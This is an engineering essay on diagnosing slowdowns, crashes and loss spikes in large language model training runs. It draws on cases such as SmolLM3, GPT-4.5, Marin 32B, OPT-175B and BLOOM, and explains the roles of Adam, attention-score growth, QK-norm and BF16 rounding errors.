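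To diagnose a slowdown, SCOUT has the peers repeat the same work on the same input, and times computation separately from communication. The computation times directly show which rank is computing slowly. Slow communication is harder to trace to one rank because every member of the group waits. But each rank belongs to several groups, so checking which rank the slow groups share can identify the slow rank. If the group of ranks 4 and 5 is slow, and so is the group of ranks 4 and 12, the problem is probably at rank 4.

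SCOUT passed all 150 launches in which Wang injected a hang or a stalled input. It also found the right rank in all three setups in which he delayed one rank's computation by 250 milliseconds. When he delayed rank 15's communication, it could only narrow the fault to ranks 14 and 15. These are good results for a first test, but the test used 16 GPUs on two machines, and Wang produced every fault in software. Nobody has shown that the method works on the messy failures of a cluster a thousand times larger. Wang estimates that the repeated work would take about 0.3% of training time in a typical configuration, but he did not measure its effect on the speed of a real job.

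With only two peers, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. If all the peers slow down together, there is no outlier.

### SmolLM3's disappearing throughput

Slowdowns that affect every machine are common. In *FLARE*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 78 subtle, lasting slowdowns, 57 sudden ones, and 127 hangs or crashes in three months on a cluster of 6,000 GPUs. They consider the lasting slowdowns the unsolved class, partly because either the team that writes the model code or the team that runs the infrastructure may be responsible.

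The best public account of someone working through such a case describes the launch of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 training run. The team had tuned the job in short trial runs and expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second. That figure must be per GPU, since 384 GPUs at that speed would need about 24 days to process the planned 11 trillion tokens. Within hours of the launch, throughput fell steeply, and sharp drops kept recurring.

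The engineers listed what had changed since the trials. The dataset was now the full 24 terabytes, the planned number of steps was about a hundred times larger, and the hardware might have deteriorated under sustained load. Neither a bigger dataset nor more planned steps seemed likely to slow down a training step, so they suspected the hardware first.

Their monitoring showed that the big fall coincided with spikes in the time it took to read from disk. The data was on shared network storage that keeps frequently used files nearby and moves the rest to slower remote storage. Other teams were using the same system, and it was nearly full, so it had begun moving parts of the training data to the remote storage during the run. The engineers copied the whole dataset to the local drives of every machine. A replacement machine would then need an hour and a half to copy the data from a neighbour,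 so they kept a spare machine with the data already loaded.

The drops continued and got sharper, although the hardware monitoring now showed nothing unusual. The engineers still suspected a bad component among the 384 GPUs, so they ran the job on a single machine. The same drops appeared on every machine they tried. This ruled out a single faulty machine as the cause, and also the network between machines, which a single-machine job doesn't use.

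The only item left on the list was the planned number of steps, which had seemed irrelevant. When the engineers cut it from 3.2 million to 32,000 and changed nothing else, the drops shrank. Most parts of a training job handle each batch the same way regardless of how many remain, so the engineers examined the data loader, the code that chooses and delivers the batches. It built a single index that grew with the number of steps and took up more and more shared memory. They had never used this loader for a large pretraining run. SmolLM2, the previous model, had been trained with a different one.

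To confirm the cause, they ran the same configuration on all 48 machines with the old loader, and the drops disappeared. They then copied the old loader into the new code and did not repair the faulty one. The switch brought its own trouble: the loss became noisier because the old loader read long documents straight through without shuffling the pieces, and the team had to reshuffle the data before relaunching. (A separate bug in the random seeds forced another restart later.)

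The evidence that the loader caused the drops is much stronger than the evidence for storage. Hugging Face found a plausible mechanism for the storage problem and a matching signal in the monitoring data, but the drops continued after the fix, so we can't tell from the account how much of the original fall came from storage. For the loader, the engineers changed the step count and then the loader itself while holding everything else constant, and the drops changed both times. If they had started with a run on one machine, they would have learned sooner that a large part of the problem was unrelated to scale.

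### GPT-4.5's summation bug

In a recorded conversation in April 2025, OpenAI engineers discussing the training of GPT-4.5 described a crash that occurred perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes an engineer who called it "something very easy to dismiss". A team can restart from a checkpoint after each crash and lose little time. But the OpenAI team had a rule against tolerating such errors and kept looking for the cause.

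The GPT-4.5 team had several open bugs with different symptoms and seemingly different causes, and the engineers voted on the most likely explanation. In Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes on a conversation, a speaker recalls that the true cause "got the least votes". It was a fault in a simple summation function in PyTorch, which is very widely used.

Few people would suspect that function, and OpenAI ran into the fault because of how it had built its code. According to the remarks Lockwood quotes, the model mostly ran on custom GPU programs, and the code used PyTorch's standard operations only for corner cases where speed didn't matter. Someone on the team read through the possible code paths and noticed one that OpenAI's job reached but most users' jobs never would. The engineers corrected the line, and all the outstanding bugs went away together.

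The accounts differ on the damage. Lockwood's quotations describe crashes, while Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes wrong results that gave no error. Both could be true, since the bugs had different symptoms, but the second description is a paraphrase with no supporting quotation. The main claim, that one unlikely fault caused several symptoms, comes from direct quotations of the engineers.

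Comparing ranks would probably not have revealed the cause in this case. Every rank ran the same code, so any rank that reached the rare path could crash, and replacing its machine would not have prevented further crashes. If the crashes occurred on different machines, that would have been a better clue.

It is also hard to confirm that a fix for a rare crash has worked. A job that crashes on average once in 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a crash, even with no fix. The engineer needs to see about 3,000 steps without a crash to bring that chance down to 5%. OpenAI's team could tell sooner that it had found the right line, because several bugs stopped at once.

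## Responding to a loss spike while the run goes on

Engineers have to act after a crash or a hang, but after a loss spike they can leave the run alone. The engineer on call has to decide whether to intervene before anyone knows the cause.

An engineer has five main options when the loss spikes. She can let the run continue and see whether the loss comes back down, skip the batches around the spike in case something in them caused it, roll back to an earlier checkpoint, or change a setting such as the learning rate. The most drastic option is to change the model itself partway through training. Teams often combine these. When the loss spiked during the training of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, its engineers rolled back and skipped some batches. This worked, although they never found the root cause, according to Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding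 Instabilities* (2024).

A rollback usually needs to be combined with some other change, because software that repeats the same steps on the same data with exactly the same arithmetic will produce the same spike. Even a successful rollback may help only briefly. LLM360, an open research project, had a spike in its K2 model that began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The project's notes, *K2 Spike 2*, describe a restart from checkpoint 160 that brought the loss back to normal. A second spike began at checkpoint 186, before the restarted run had caught up with the original run.

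In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (2024), Bekman and Foreman sort loss spikes into those that recover quickly, slowly or never fully. BLOOM's training run had only one spike and recovered from it in 200 steps. One of the trial runs before BLOOM also spiked and began to recover, but then its loss started climbing again. An engineer may be unable to tell these two cases apart in the first few minutes.

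### The cost of waiting

A rough calculation helps engineers choose between waiting and rolling back. If the job uses 1,000 chips, the last clean checkpoint is two hours old, and a restart takes half an hour, rolling back at once loses 1,000 × 2.5 = 2,500 chip-hours.

Now suppose the engineer watches the loss for four more hours. If it recovers, she has lost nothing. If it doesn't, she rolls back to the same checkpoint and has lost 6.5 hours, or 6,500 chip-hours. With a 20% chance that the loss won't recover, waiting wastes 1,300 chip-hours on average, about half as many as rolling back at once.

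In general, waiting loses less time on average than rolling back immediately if the chance of no recovery is below R/(R + W), where R is the number of hours an immediate rollback would lose and W is the number of hours the engineer is prepared to watch. If R is 2.5 hours, the threshold falls quickly as W increases.

| Hours of watching (W) | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of no recovery is below |
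|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 24 | 9% |

An engineer who waits should therefore set a deadline and stick to it. The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies the compute lost under either choice. The right decision is the same for a cluster of any size, although a wrong one wastes more compute on a bigger cluster.

The calculation so far leaves out the worst outcome, in which the loss seems to recover but the weights stay slightly damaged. If the team notices this a week later and has to go back to the same checkpoint, it loses 170.5 hours, or 170,500 chip-hours. Even a 1% chance of this adds about 1,700 chip-hours to the average compute wasted by waiting, bringing it to 3,000 and making immediate rollback the better choice. The break-even chance is about 0.7%. Nobody has published a measurement of how often spikes leave hidden damage, so the decision can depend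 on the engineer's guess.

The calculation also depends on the rollback working. If the model or its settings caused the spike, the loss will spike again from any checkpoint, and the engineer will have spent time and compute on the rollback without fixing anything.

### Marin's 32B run

Marin, which began at Stanford, trained its 32B model in the summer of 2025, when the team was down to one full-time research engineer. On most days one person kept the run going while mostly working on other projects, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The recipe was largely a scaled-up version of Marin's recipe for a model with 8 billion weights. For most of the run, each step processed about 33.6 million tokens.

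The loss spiked much more often than in Marin's earlier runs, but each time it soon recovered. Because Marin trains in public, outsiders saw the loss curve and offered advice. Some told the team that the run was doomed, others hedged, and some people the team trusted said privately that things were probably fine. The team found that the new model was well ahead of the 8B model at the same amount of computation, which supported the optimistic view. But the two runs used different data and very different batch sizes, so the comparison couldn't show whether the spikes were harming the model. Marin let the run continue and added safeguards.

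The Marin team first adjusted gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a limit. The limit was 1.0, but the usual gradient norm in this run was about 0.2, so a gradient could reach five times its normal size before it was clipped. At about step 56,400 the team lowered the limit to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

Gradient clipping gives only loose control over how far the weights move, because Adam rescales the gradient afterwards. If a weight's gradients have been tiny for a while, even a clipped gradient can move it a long way. The team found that the update norm always jumped before the gradient norm did, so at about step 72,200 they began clipping the updates. They capped each update's norm at two standard deviations above the mean, with both statistics computed from the last 128 update norms.

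Marin also added an option, modelled on one in the open OLMo project, to skip an update if its norm passed a similar threshold. But if update norms follow a bell curve, about one step in 44 will be more than two standard deviations above the mean by chance, and the software will discard that step's work although nothing is wrong.

At around step 74,000 the team accidentally switched update clipping off, and it stayed off until about step 80,000. According to Marin's retrospective, this may have contributed to the more serious instability of that period. The accident also weakens the evidence about whether clipping works, because clipping had been running for only about 1,800 steps beforehand, a short trial for a problem that had developed over tens of thousands of steps. The team concluded that clipping didn't prevent spikes but may have made them milder.

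Near step 80,000, the loss spiked and did not return to its earlier level. In its first account of the episode, begun that June, the Marin team called this the "Bad Spike" and remarked that it was tiny in absolute terms. Earlier, taller spikes had done no visible harm. An engineer watching for this kind of damage should therefore compare the loss before and after a spike and give less weight to its height. ByteDance's alarm for a fivefold jump would presumably have missed this one.

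The team tried skipping the step where the spike occurred, but that didn't help. Next it rebuilt the optimizer's state, an attempt it called "necromancy". The update-clipping rule needs a history of recent update norms, so the team took that history from the last good checkpoint and restarted from step 80,000. The gradients stayed stable for a few thousand steps, and then the spikes returned.

Then the team replaced Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. It raised the learning rate to 0.002, from a peak of 0.0007 with Adam, but kept the old schedule to avoid a full round of tuning. The loss looked better at first, partly because the learning rate was still warming up for the weights that Adam continued to handle, and a low learning rate tends to lower the loss for a while. Later the loss climbed steadily, and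 the team abandoned the attempt. The result is weak evidence about Muon in general, since Marin had not tuned it for this model.

Finally, Marin changed the model by adding QK-norm, which rescales the vectors that the attention layers compare so that the attention scores can't grow without limit. The team loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the new design, kept the optimizer's state, and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss jumped once, because the old weights had been trained without the new component, and then fell again. The spikes did not return in the remaining 80,000 steps of that phase.

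Starting from scratch would have meant repeating 2.68 trillion tokens of training, 42% of what went into the finished model. The new design recovered within a few hundred steps. Marin's first account puts the recovery at about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 190 steps, and its retrospective puts it at about 10 billion, or roughly 300. Both points fall well within the 1,000-step warm-up, so we can't tell from either figure when the model had recovered at the full learning rate. If the learning rate rose in a straight line from zero, it had reached only 19% of its peak at the earlier point and 30% at the later one. According to the first account, the loss dipped too low during the warm-up and then settled slightly below its old level, which is better evidence that the change worked.

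### What QK-norm's success proves

Marin added QK-norm to the model and changed the learning rate at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, the team would have needed to restart from step 80,000 with the same learning-rate warm-up but without QK-norm.

| Restart from step 80,000 | QK-norm | Learning-rate warm-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt optimizer state | no | not reported | spikes returned after a few thousand steps |
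| Muon | no | yes, for the weights that Adam handled | loss eventually climbed |
| New model design | yes | 1,000 steps | no spikes in 80,000 steps |
| Missing comparison | no | 1,000 steps | unknown |

The missing run would not have needed much compute. The rebuilt optimizer state had failed within a few thousand steps, so 5,000 steps might have been enough, or about 2.6% of the tokens used to train the finished model. But the team had one engineer and its main run had just started working, so it had an obvious reason to skip the extra run.

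Even without that comparison, QK-norm is the much more likely fix. The learning rate was back at its full value after 1,000 steps, and the run stayed stable for another 79,000. The Muon attempt also included a partial warm-up and still failed, although this is weaker evidence because that attempt changed the optimizer too. Marin cites earlier reports from the OLMo team and Google DeepMind that QK-norm makes large models less prone to spikes.

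It is less clear what caused the instability than what fixed it. Marin concludes from the failed restarts that the problem was rooted in the model's attention layers. Those failures are evidence against the optimizer's state as the cause, but they don't single out attention. For example, the learning rate may have been too high for the original design, and QK-norm may have let the model tolerate it. Marin's peak rate was seven times the one Zhang and colleagues used for their 30-billion-weight OPT model. The comparison is only suggestive, because Marin's batches were also eight times larger, which usually permits a higher rate. But neither of Marin's accounts mentions trying a lower learning rate for the rest of the run, which had been the main remedy for OPT-175B.

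Marin itself points out that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and that the right settings might make it unnecessary. Whether QK-norm was necessary hardly mattered for the 32B run, since the spikes had stopped, but a team planning its next run has to choose between adding it and lowering the learning rate.

All the restarts that Marin describes began at step 80,000, after about 6,000 steps without update clipping. Marin could also have tested the safeguards by restarting from step 72,000 with clipping on, which would have shown whether the accidental lack of clipping did the damage. That would have repeated 8,000 steps, a tenth of the training done by then.

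Marin considered using QK-norm from the start but decided against it because the 8B model and a 70B trial run had both trained stably without it. (The first account names the smooth trials as 22B and 70B.) The retrospective now calls this "hubris", though it is natural to expect a model to be stable when a smaller and a larger one are. Marin doesn't give the length of the 70B trial, but the 32B run behaved more or less as expected for about 70,000 steps, so a much shorter trial could not have ruled out the failure that came at 80,000.

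The OPT models are another reason not to judge stability by size. Zhang's team found its model with 66 billion weights even more unstable than the one with 175 billion, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), unofficial notes on a workshop where Zhang spoke. Models of different sizes usually also differ in learning rate, batch size and shape, and any of these can affect stability more than size does.

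### OPT-175B's repeated restarts

Meta's engineers had about three months on roughly 1,000 GPUs to train OPT-175B, which needed 33 days of uninterrupted computing. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. After that, hardware faults and diverging losses (losses that kept rising) interrupted the run so often that it was up only 52% to 59% of the time, according to an estimate in Lockwood's *OPT 175B*.

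When the loss diverged, the OPT team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author, listed the rates in slides for a later talk at Stanford. The planned maximum was 0.00012. By the 42nd restart of the final configuration, the team had cut the rate from 0.00009 to 0.00006, and over the next few restarts they lowered it to 0.000054 and then 0.00004. They then raised it back to 0.00006, cut it to 0.000045, and ended at 0.00003, a quarter of the planned maximum.

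The choice of checkpoint was more systematic than the choice of learning rate. OPT kept its weights in FP16, where very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor before the backward pass, which enlarged every gradient by the same factor, and then divided the gradients by that factor afterwards. The software lowered the factor when a gradient overflowed FP16 and raised it after a period without overflows. If the factor keeps falling, gradients are still overflowing even though the software magnifies them less, and once the factor is below 1.0, the software is shrinking them.

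Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences coincided with this factor crashing towards zero and a jump in the size of the final layer's outputs. They therefore looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the outputs shrank instead of growing without limit. A team can check the factor in the saved logs. But to see how the outputs behave after a restart with new settings, it has to train the model for a while from that checkpoint, so finding a suitable one might take several attempts.

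Besides lowering the learning rate, the team reduced the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 early in the run, which helped. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. Switching to a newer version of Megatron, the library that supplied much of the training code, reduced the growth of the outputs and made training faster.

The least successful change was the switch to a simpler optimizer. The engineers first tried to imitate plain gradient descent by changing Adam's settings. Adam divides by √v + ε, where ε is normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 100, it is so much larger than √v that Adam divides every gradient by about the same amount. The engineers raised the learning rate a hundredfold to compensate. They also meant to turn off the running average of the gradients, m, so that each update would depend only on the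 latest batch. After six restarts they discovered that the running average was still on, and Zhang's slides describe the results as void. They then tried actual plain gradient descent, which didn't seem to improve anything, though the learning rate was probably too low for a fair test.

Marin's engineers made a similar mistake when they ran for 6,000 steps without the clipping they thought was on. In both cases, the engineers drew conclusions about a setting that was not in effect. Logging the values the optimizer actually uses, and checking them right after each restart, would catch this with little effort.

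According to Teague's notes, the OPT team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate. The team made several changes and had many hardware failures in the same weeks, so nobody can now work out how much each change helped. The evidence is strongest for lowering the learning rate, because the team did so repeatedly and training continued each time. But each restart also began from a different checkpoint, and some divergences might have gone away without the lower rate. The team also had no parallel run at the original rate, so it could not measure how much the slower learning reduced the model's final quality.

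### The failed trials before BLOOM

While still developing features for its final model, BigScience trained a test model with 104 billion weights to provoke instabilities before the main run. It expected them to appear at around that size. According to the project's notes, *tr8-104B-wide*, either a very deep model, with many layers, or a very wide one could provoke them. The team chose a wide model, with only 32 layers and 16,384 values passing between them for each token. Its ratio of width to depth was 512, compared with a usual 150 to 200.

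The team also prepared for spikes. It saved a checkpoint every 300 steps to keep rollbacks short, and it logged every step so that it could look up the text in the batch if the loss jumped.

The experiment produced the instabilities it was meant to produce, but the engineers couldn't get rid of them. Bekman and Foreman list it under the heading "A very failed training". Run after run diverged early. The engineers halved the learning rate, lengthened the warm-up, changed Adam's averaging and reordered the arithmetic in the attention layers. They skipped the data from unstable stretches, and they tried new random seeds, which usually only moved the instability elsewhere. The loss took about 2,000 steps to recover from one large spike. More often the run didn't recover, and sometimes the loss drifted upwards without a spike.

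The trials left the team with several suspected causes. One was the narrow range of the FP16 format, and another was the large amount of garbage in the data. A third was the initial weights, which were drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the default in the training code. The engineers came to think this was much too large for such a wide model.

The third suspect matters because random weights change the size of the signal passing through a layer. Each output of a layer is a sum of one product per input, so its typical size is the typical input size multiplied by σ√h, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and h is the width. For the 104B model, σ√h is 0.02 × √16,384 = 2.56, so a single matrix makes its signal about two and a half times as large. For BLOOM, BigScience used a rule from an earlier model with 530 billion weights, σ = √(1/(3h)). At BLOOM's width of 14,336,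 this gave a σ of 0.0048 and a multiplier of 0.58.

BLOOM trained almost without incident. Before that run, BigScience had changed the number format from FP16 to BF16, cleaned the data, reduced the starting weights and made the model narrower. It had also moved to newer GPUs and added a normalization step right after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Any of these changes could have helped, and the project's members differ on which ones did. The paper *BLOOM* (2022) presents FP16 as a possible cause of the failed trials, but then says that training in BF16 "proved to solve the instability problem". Bekman and Foreman credit BF16, the cleaner data and the normalization step together, and elsewhere call the smaller starting weights crucial as well.

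The second version is easier to defend, because BigScience never trained BLOOM with only the number format changed. BF16 is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable run. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes a model with 130 billion weights trained in FP16. Its developers stabilised it by shrinking the gradients of the embedding layer, and shrinking them further helped again when three more spikes appeared. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes that training in BF16 can still become unstable.

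The next team needs to know which of the changes were necessary, because at least one did some harm. BigScience took the extra normalization step from *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021), which had tested it on models with 200 million weights. The step improved predictions at that size, but the models were too small to show whether it prevented instabilities. BigScience saw it help in the 104B trials, which used FP16, and kept it for BLOOM. GLM-130B's developers rejected it, citing BigScience's own finding that it makes a model worse at tasks it has seen no examples of. BLOOM used BF16 and cleaner data, so it may not have needed the step.

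## Finding out why the loss spiked

A team can recover from a loss spike without learning its cause, but the cause determines whether the loss will spike again after a rollback. The main suspected causes are outdated averages in the optimizer, attention scores that grow too large, rounding errors, and weights that shrink too far. A faulty chip can also make the loss spike. The loss curve alone may not show which of these caused it.

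### PaLM's replay test

The loss spiked roughly 20 times while Google trained PaLM, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training. Bad text was an obvious possible cause, and *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google's engineers tested for it. They restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had read just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike this time, nor did it spike when they later fed the skipped batches to the model.

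| State of the model | Batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the spike | original | spike |
| Shortly before the spike | later ones | no spike |
| A different state | original | no spike |

If the text alone had caused the spike, the same text should have caused one from the other model state too. Skipping the batches should not have helped if the state alone had caused it, but this inference is weaker because the restarted model learned from different text and its state soon changed as well. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the batch and the state acted together. A one-time hardware error could also explain the results. To rule that out, engineers can rerun the original batches from the original checkpoint and see whether the spike returns.

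The training text can still be a necessary part of the cause. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to clean text and trained four models on it that differed only in their random seed. Two of the four diverged. On the clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size tested.

Skipping a batch may therefore remove the trigger but leave the model just as vulnerable. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues provoked short spikes in small models. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion weights, describes a version of the PaLM remedy that uses less compute. When the software detects a spike, it skips that update and puts the text back into the training data at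 a random later point. This is reasonable if the same text is harmless when the model is in a different state.

### When Adam's averages are out of date

At every step, Adam updates its two running averages for each weight using the latest gradient, g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

β₁ is usually 0.9. β₂ is often 0.999 or 0.95, and the higher it is, the longer v takes to react to a change.

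Suppose a weight's gradient has stayed at 0.001 for a long time, so that m and √v are both 0.001 and each move is η. Then the gradient jumps to 0.1. With β₂ at 0.999, m rises to 0.0109 and v to 0.000011. That makes √v only 0.0033, so the weight moves by 3.3η. If the gradient stays at 0.1, m approaches its new level faster than v does, and the moves keep growing to a peak of 6.6η on the twelfth step. With β₂ at 0.95, the first move is 0.5η and the later ones never exceed 1.1η.

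In this example the gradient jumps for no stated reason. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how Adam can cause the jump. They start from a simple loss, ½θ², which is a bowl with its lowest point at θ = 0. Plain gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − η at each step, so if η is above 2, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. Adam's effective step size is η/√v. When training goes well, the gradients shrink, so v shrinks and the effective step size rises.

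Momentum, the averaging in m, raises the limit from 2 to 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38 when β₁ is 0.9. In their experiments, the loss spiked whenever η/√v reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. The gradient then began to grow, but v kept falling because old values still dominated its average. In one run with β₂ at 0.99, v took 63 steps to start rising and bring the loss back down. With much shorter averages (β₁ at 0.6 and β₂ at 0.5), v kept pace with the gradient and the loss only wobbled.

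A real model has billions of weights, and the loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the current gradient, after Adam's rescaling, and compare it with 2/η. In a language model with about 10 million weights, this curvature stayed above 2/η at each of the seven spikes and at no other time. They found the same pattern at one spike they examined in a model with 187 million weights, where lowering β₂ also made spikes rarer.

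Evidence from larger runs is more mixed. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) also traces spikes to an outdated v, mainly in the first layer, and reports fewer spikes with a lower β₂. But a low β₂ does not always prevent spikes. Molybog and colleagues set it to 0.95 for their model with 546 billion weights, and the loss still spiked repeatedly.

Researchers who studied a 546-billion-weight model attribute its loss spikes to a different part of Adam, the small constant ε that it adds to √v. The gradients of some early layers had fallen below ε, which was 10⁻⁸. Adam moves a weight by only 0.09η if its gradient holds steady at 10⁻⁹, but by 0.91η if the gradient settles at 10⁻⁷. A batch that suddenly produces larger gradients in those early layers can therefore move all their weights at once, and the resulting change produces still larger gradients.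 The researchers saw early-layer gradients jump one step before the loss did. They also found an unusual two-peaked distribution of updates in some layers of the large model, but not in their 7- and 30-billion-weight models, which had no spikes. Their theory does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover.

To check for an outdated average, an engineer can log the ratio g²/v for each layer. A ratio far above 1 just before the spike would suggest that Adam caused it. She can then test this by replaying the same batches from the same checkpoint with a lower β₂. Raising ε is a poorer test. When Bai and colleagues raised it to 0.1 at the start of a spike in a small network, the spike disappeared, but a large ε shrinks every update, so it could also suppress spikes with other causes.

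*COPUS* describes a loss spike at a time known in advance, when the batch size and learning rate went up together. The paper attributes the spike to an outdated v. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a larger batch usually makes gradients smaller, so the old v should have made the steps too small. The higher learning rate may have been enough to cause the spike by itself.

### When attention scores grow

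An attention layer computes how much each token should draw on the others. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k. To score how much one token should draw on another, the layer takes q from the first and k from the second and computes q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the first token's scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

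With two scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 88% and 12%. With scores of 20 and 0, the softmax is saturated, and the second token's weight is about two billionths. The gradient that would shift attention between the two tokens is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one of the weights. This factor falls from about 0.1 to about 0.000000002, so the layer can hardly learn to change which token it attends to. Large scores also make attention unstable when the scores are similar. If two tokens both score about 1,000, a 1% change in one score is a change of 10, enough to move almost all the attention from one token to the other.

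Google researchers saw this failure in image models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that models with around 8 billion weights diverged after a few thousand steps, when attention scores were huge and attention fell almost entirely on single tokens. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) shows that much smaller models fail the same way at high learning rates. In those smaller models, the queries and keys had grown longer, but the angle between them had not changed much.

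QK-norm addresses this directly. In its simplest form, it divides each query and key by its root mean square:

q̂ = q / √((q₁² + … + q_d²)/d)

q̂ and k̂ always have length √d, whatever the lengths of q and k. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so q̂·k̂ is at most d, and the score q̂·k̂/√d is at most √d. For vectors with 128 components, a common choice, every score is between about −11.3 and 11.3. Many models then multiply the normalized vectors by learned factors, and the limit rises if those factors grow. In the image model with 8 billion weights, QK-norm stopped the divergence.

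The Chinese lab Moonshot used another remedy, QK-clip, for its Kimi K2 model. After a training step, the software finds the largest score S in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer does in parallel). If S is over a limit τ, the software multiplies only that head's query weights and key weights by √(τ/S) each, which multiplies its scores by τ/S. For example, if the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, the software halves both sets of weights and the score drops to 100.

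Moonshot combined QK-clip with the Muon optimizer and called the result MuonClip. It reported using MuonClip to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, 2026). No other remedy discussed here has as good a record at that scale, although one run can't show how many spikes the clip prevented. But in *Musec* (2026), MuonClip diverged on a small GPT model at the highest learning rate tested, while a method that directly limits Muon's momentum converged.

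An engineer who suspects that attention caused the spike should plot the largest attention score in each head over thousands of steps. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes earlier reports of scores that climbed steadily, often almost linearly, before the gradients spiked. Large scores alone are weak evidence of a problem. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores of about 4,800 in the finished Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, where 26 to 28 heads exceeded Moonshot's limit of 100. The scores did not grow during further training, so a fixed alarm at 100 would have been a false alarm.

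### Rounding errors in flash attention

Flash attention is a widely used method that computes attention in small blocks, so the chip never has to store the full table of attention scores. For over two years, people training GPT-2 models with it in BF16 reported that the loss sometimes exploded after several thousand steps. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Haiquan Qiu and Quanming Yao traced the failure to a single addition.

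The engineers first recorded the exact order of the batches in a failing run, so that every later run would train on the same text in the same order. Then they changed one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence as one block | still failed |
| Use flash attention only in layer 2 | still failed |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
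| Compute one backward-pass term, δ, with an equivalent formula | stable |
| Compute the attention output O in FP32 | stable |

The first result ruled out the block-by-block method as the cause. The next two traced the fault to layer 2, where the weights had grown abnormally. The last two showed that rounding errors in O were entering the gradient through δ, which is computed for each token by multiplying O by its gradient and summing the results. Using FP32 for O in six of the layer's twelve heads was enough to stabilise training.

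Rounding errors usually cancel out because some are positive and some negative, but here they didn't. Before normalizing the attention weights, flash attention scales them so that the highest-scoring token gets a weight of exactly 1. If two tokens tie, both get 1, and the chip adds their values at full size. BF16 numbers are multiples of 1/64 between 2 and 4, but only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. If both values are between −2 and −4, their sum is therefore either a number that BF16 can hold or exactly halfway between two such numbers. Small negative contributions from other tokens make the halfway sums round to the more negative of the two. In one example, the true sum was −4.70399 and the chip stored −4.71875.

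Each error was tiny, but the errors in δ also had a consistent sign and pushed the query weights in nearly the same direction step after step. Qiu and Yao changed the scaling so that tied tokens get weights below 1. This doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it kept a small GPT-2 model stable for 600,000 steps and a medium one for 100,000.

This is the most complete diagnosis of a loss explosion described here, because each step changed one thing and the final fix followed from the proposed cause. But it covers one failure in one old family of models, and it depended on rerunning that failure many times on four GPUs. Qiu and Yao also suggest that QK-norm helps by breaking up the pattern that lets rounding errors accumulate. If they are right, engineers can't tell from a successful restart with QK-norm, such as Marin's, whether growing scores or rounding errors caused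 the spikes.

### Rounding errors in the final layer

Chen and colleagues found another rounding problem in the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a number called an output logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a steady drift shared equally by all the logits would be harmless in exact arithmetic.

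In BF16, adding the same amount to every logit can change the probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits of 0.5 and 1.4, which gives the second a probability of 71%. If both logits drift up by 300, they should become 300.5 and 301.4. But BF16 can hold only even numbers at that size, so the chip stores 300 and 302, and the second token's probability rises to 88%.

Adam makes the average logit drift. The gradients of the logits always sum to zero, because raising one token's probability lowers the others. But Adam divides the gradients for common and rare tokens by different amounts, so its updates no longer sum to zero.

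The researchers trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights at deliberately high learning rates. In the smallest model, they varied only the precision of the last layer. The run that used only BF16 there diverged first, and the run that mixed BF16 and FP32 diverged later. The FP32 run stayed stable to the end, even though its logits grew too. Because only the precision differed, this comparison is a clean test of whether rounding errors caused the divergence. All the runs used QK-norm, so QK-norm does not prevent this kind of failure.

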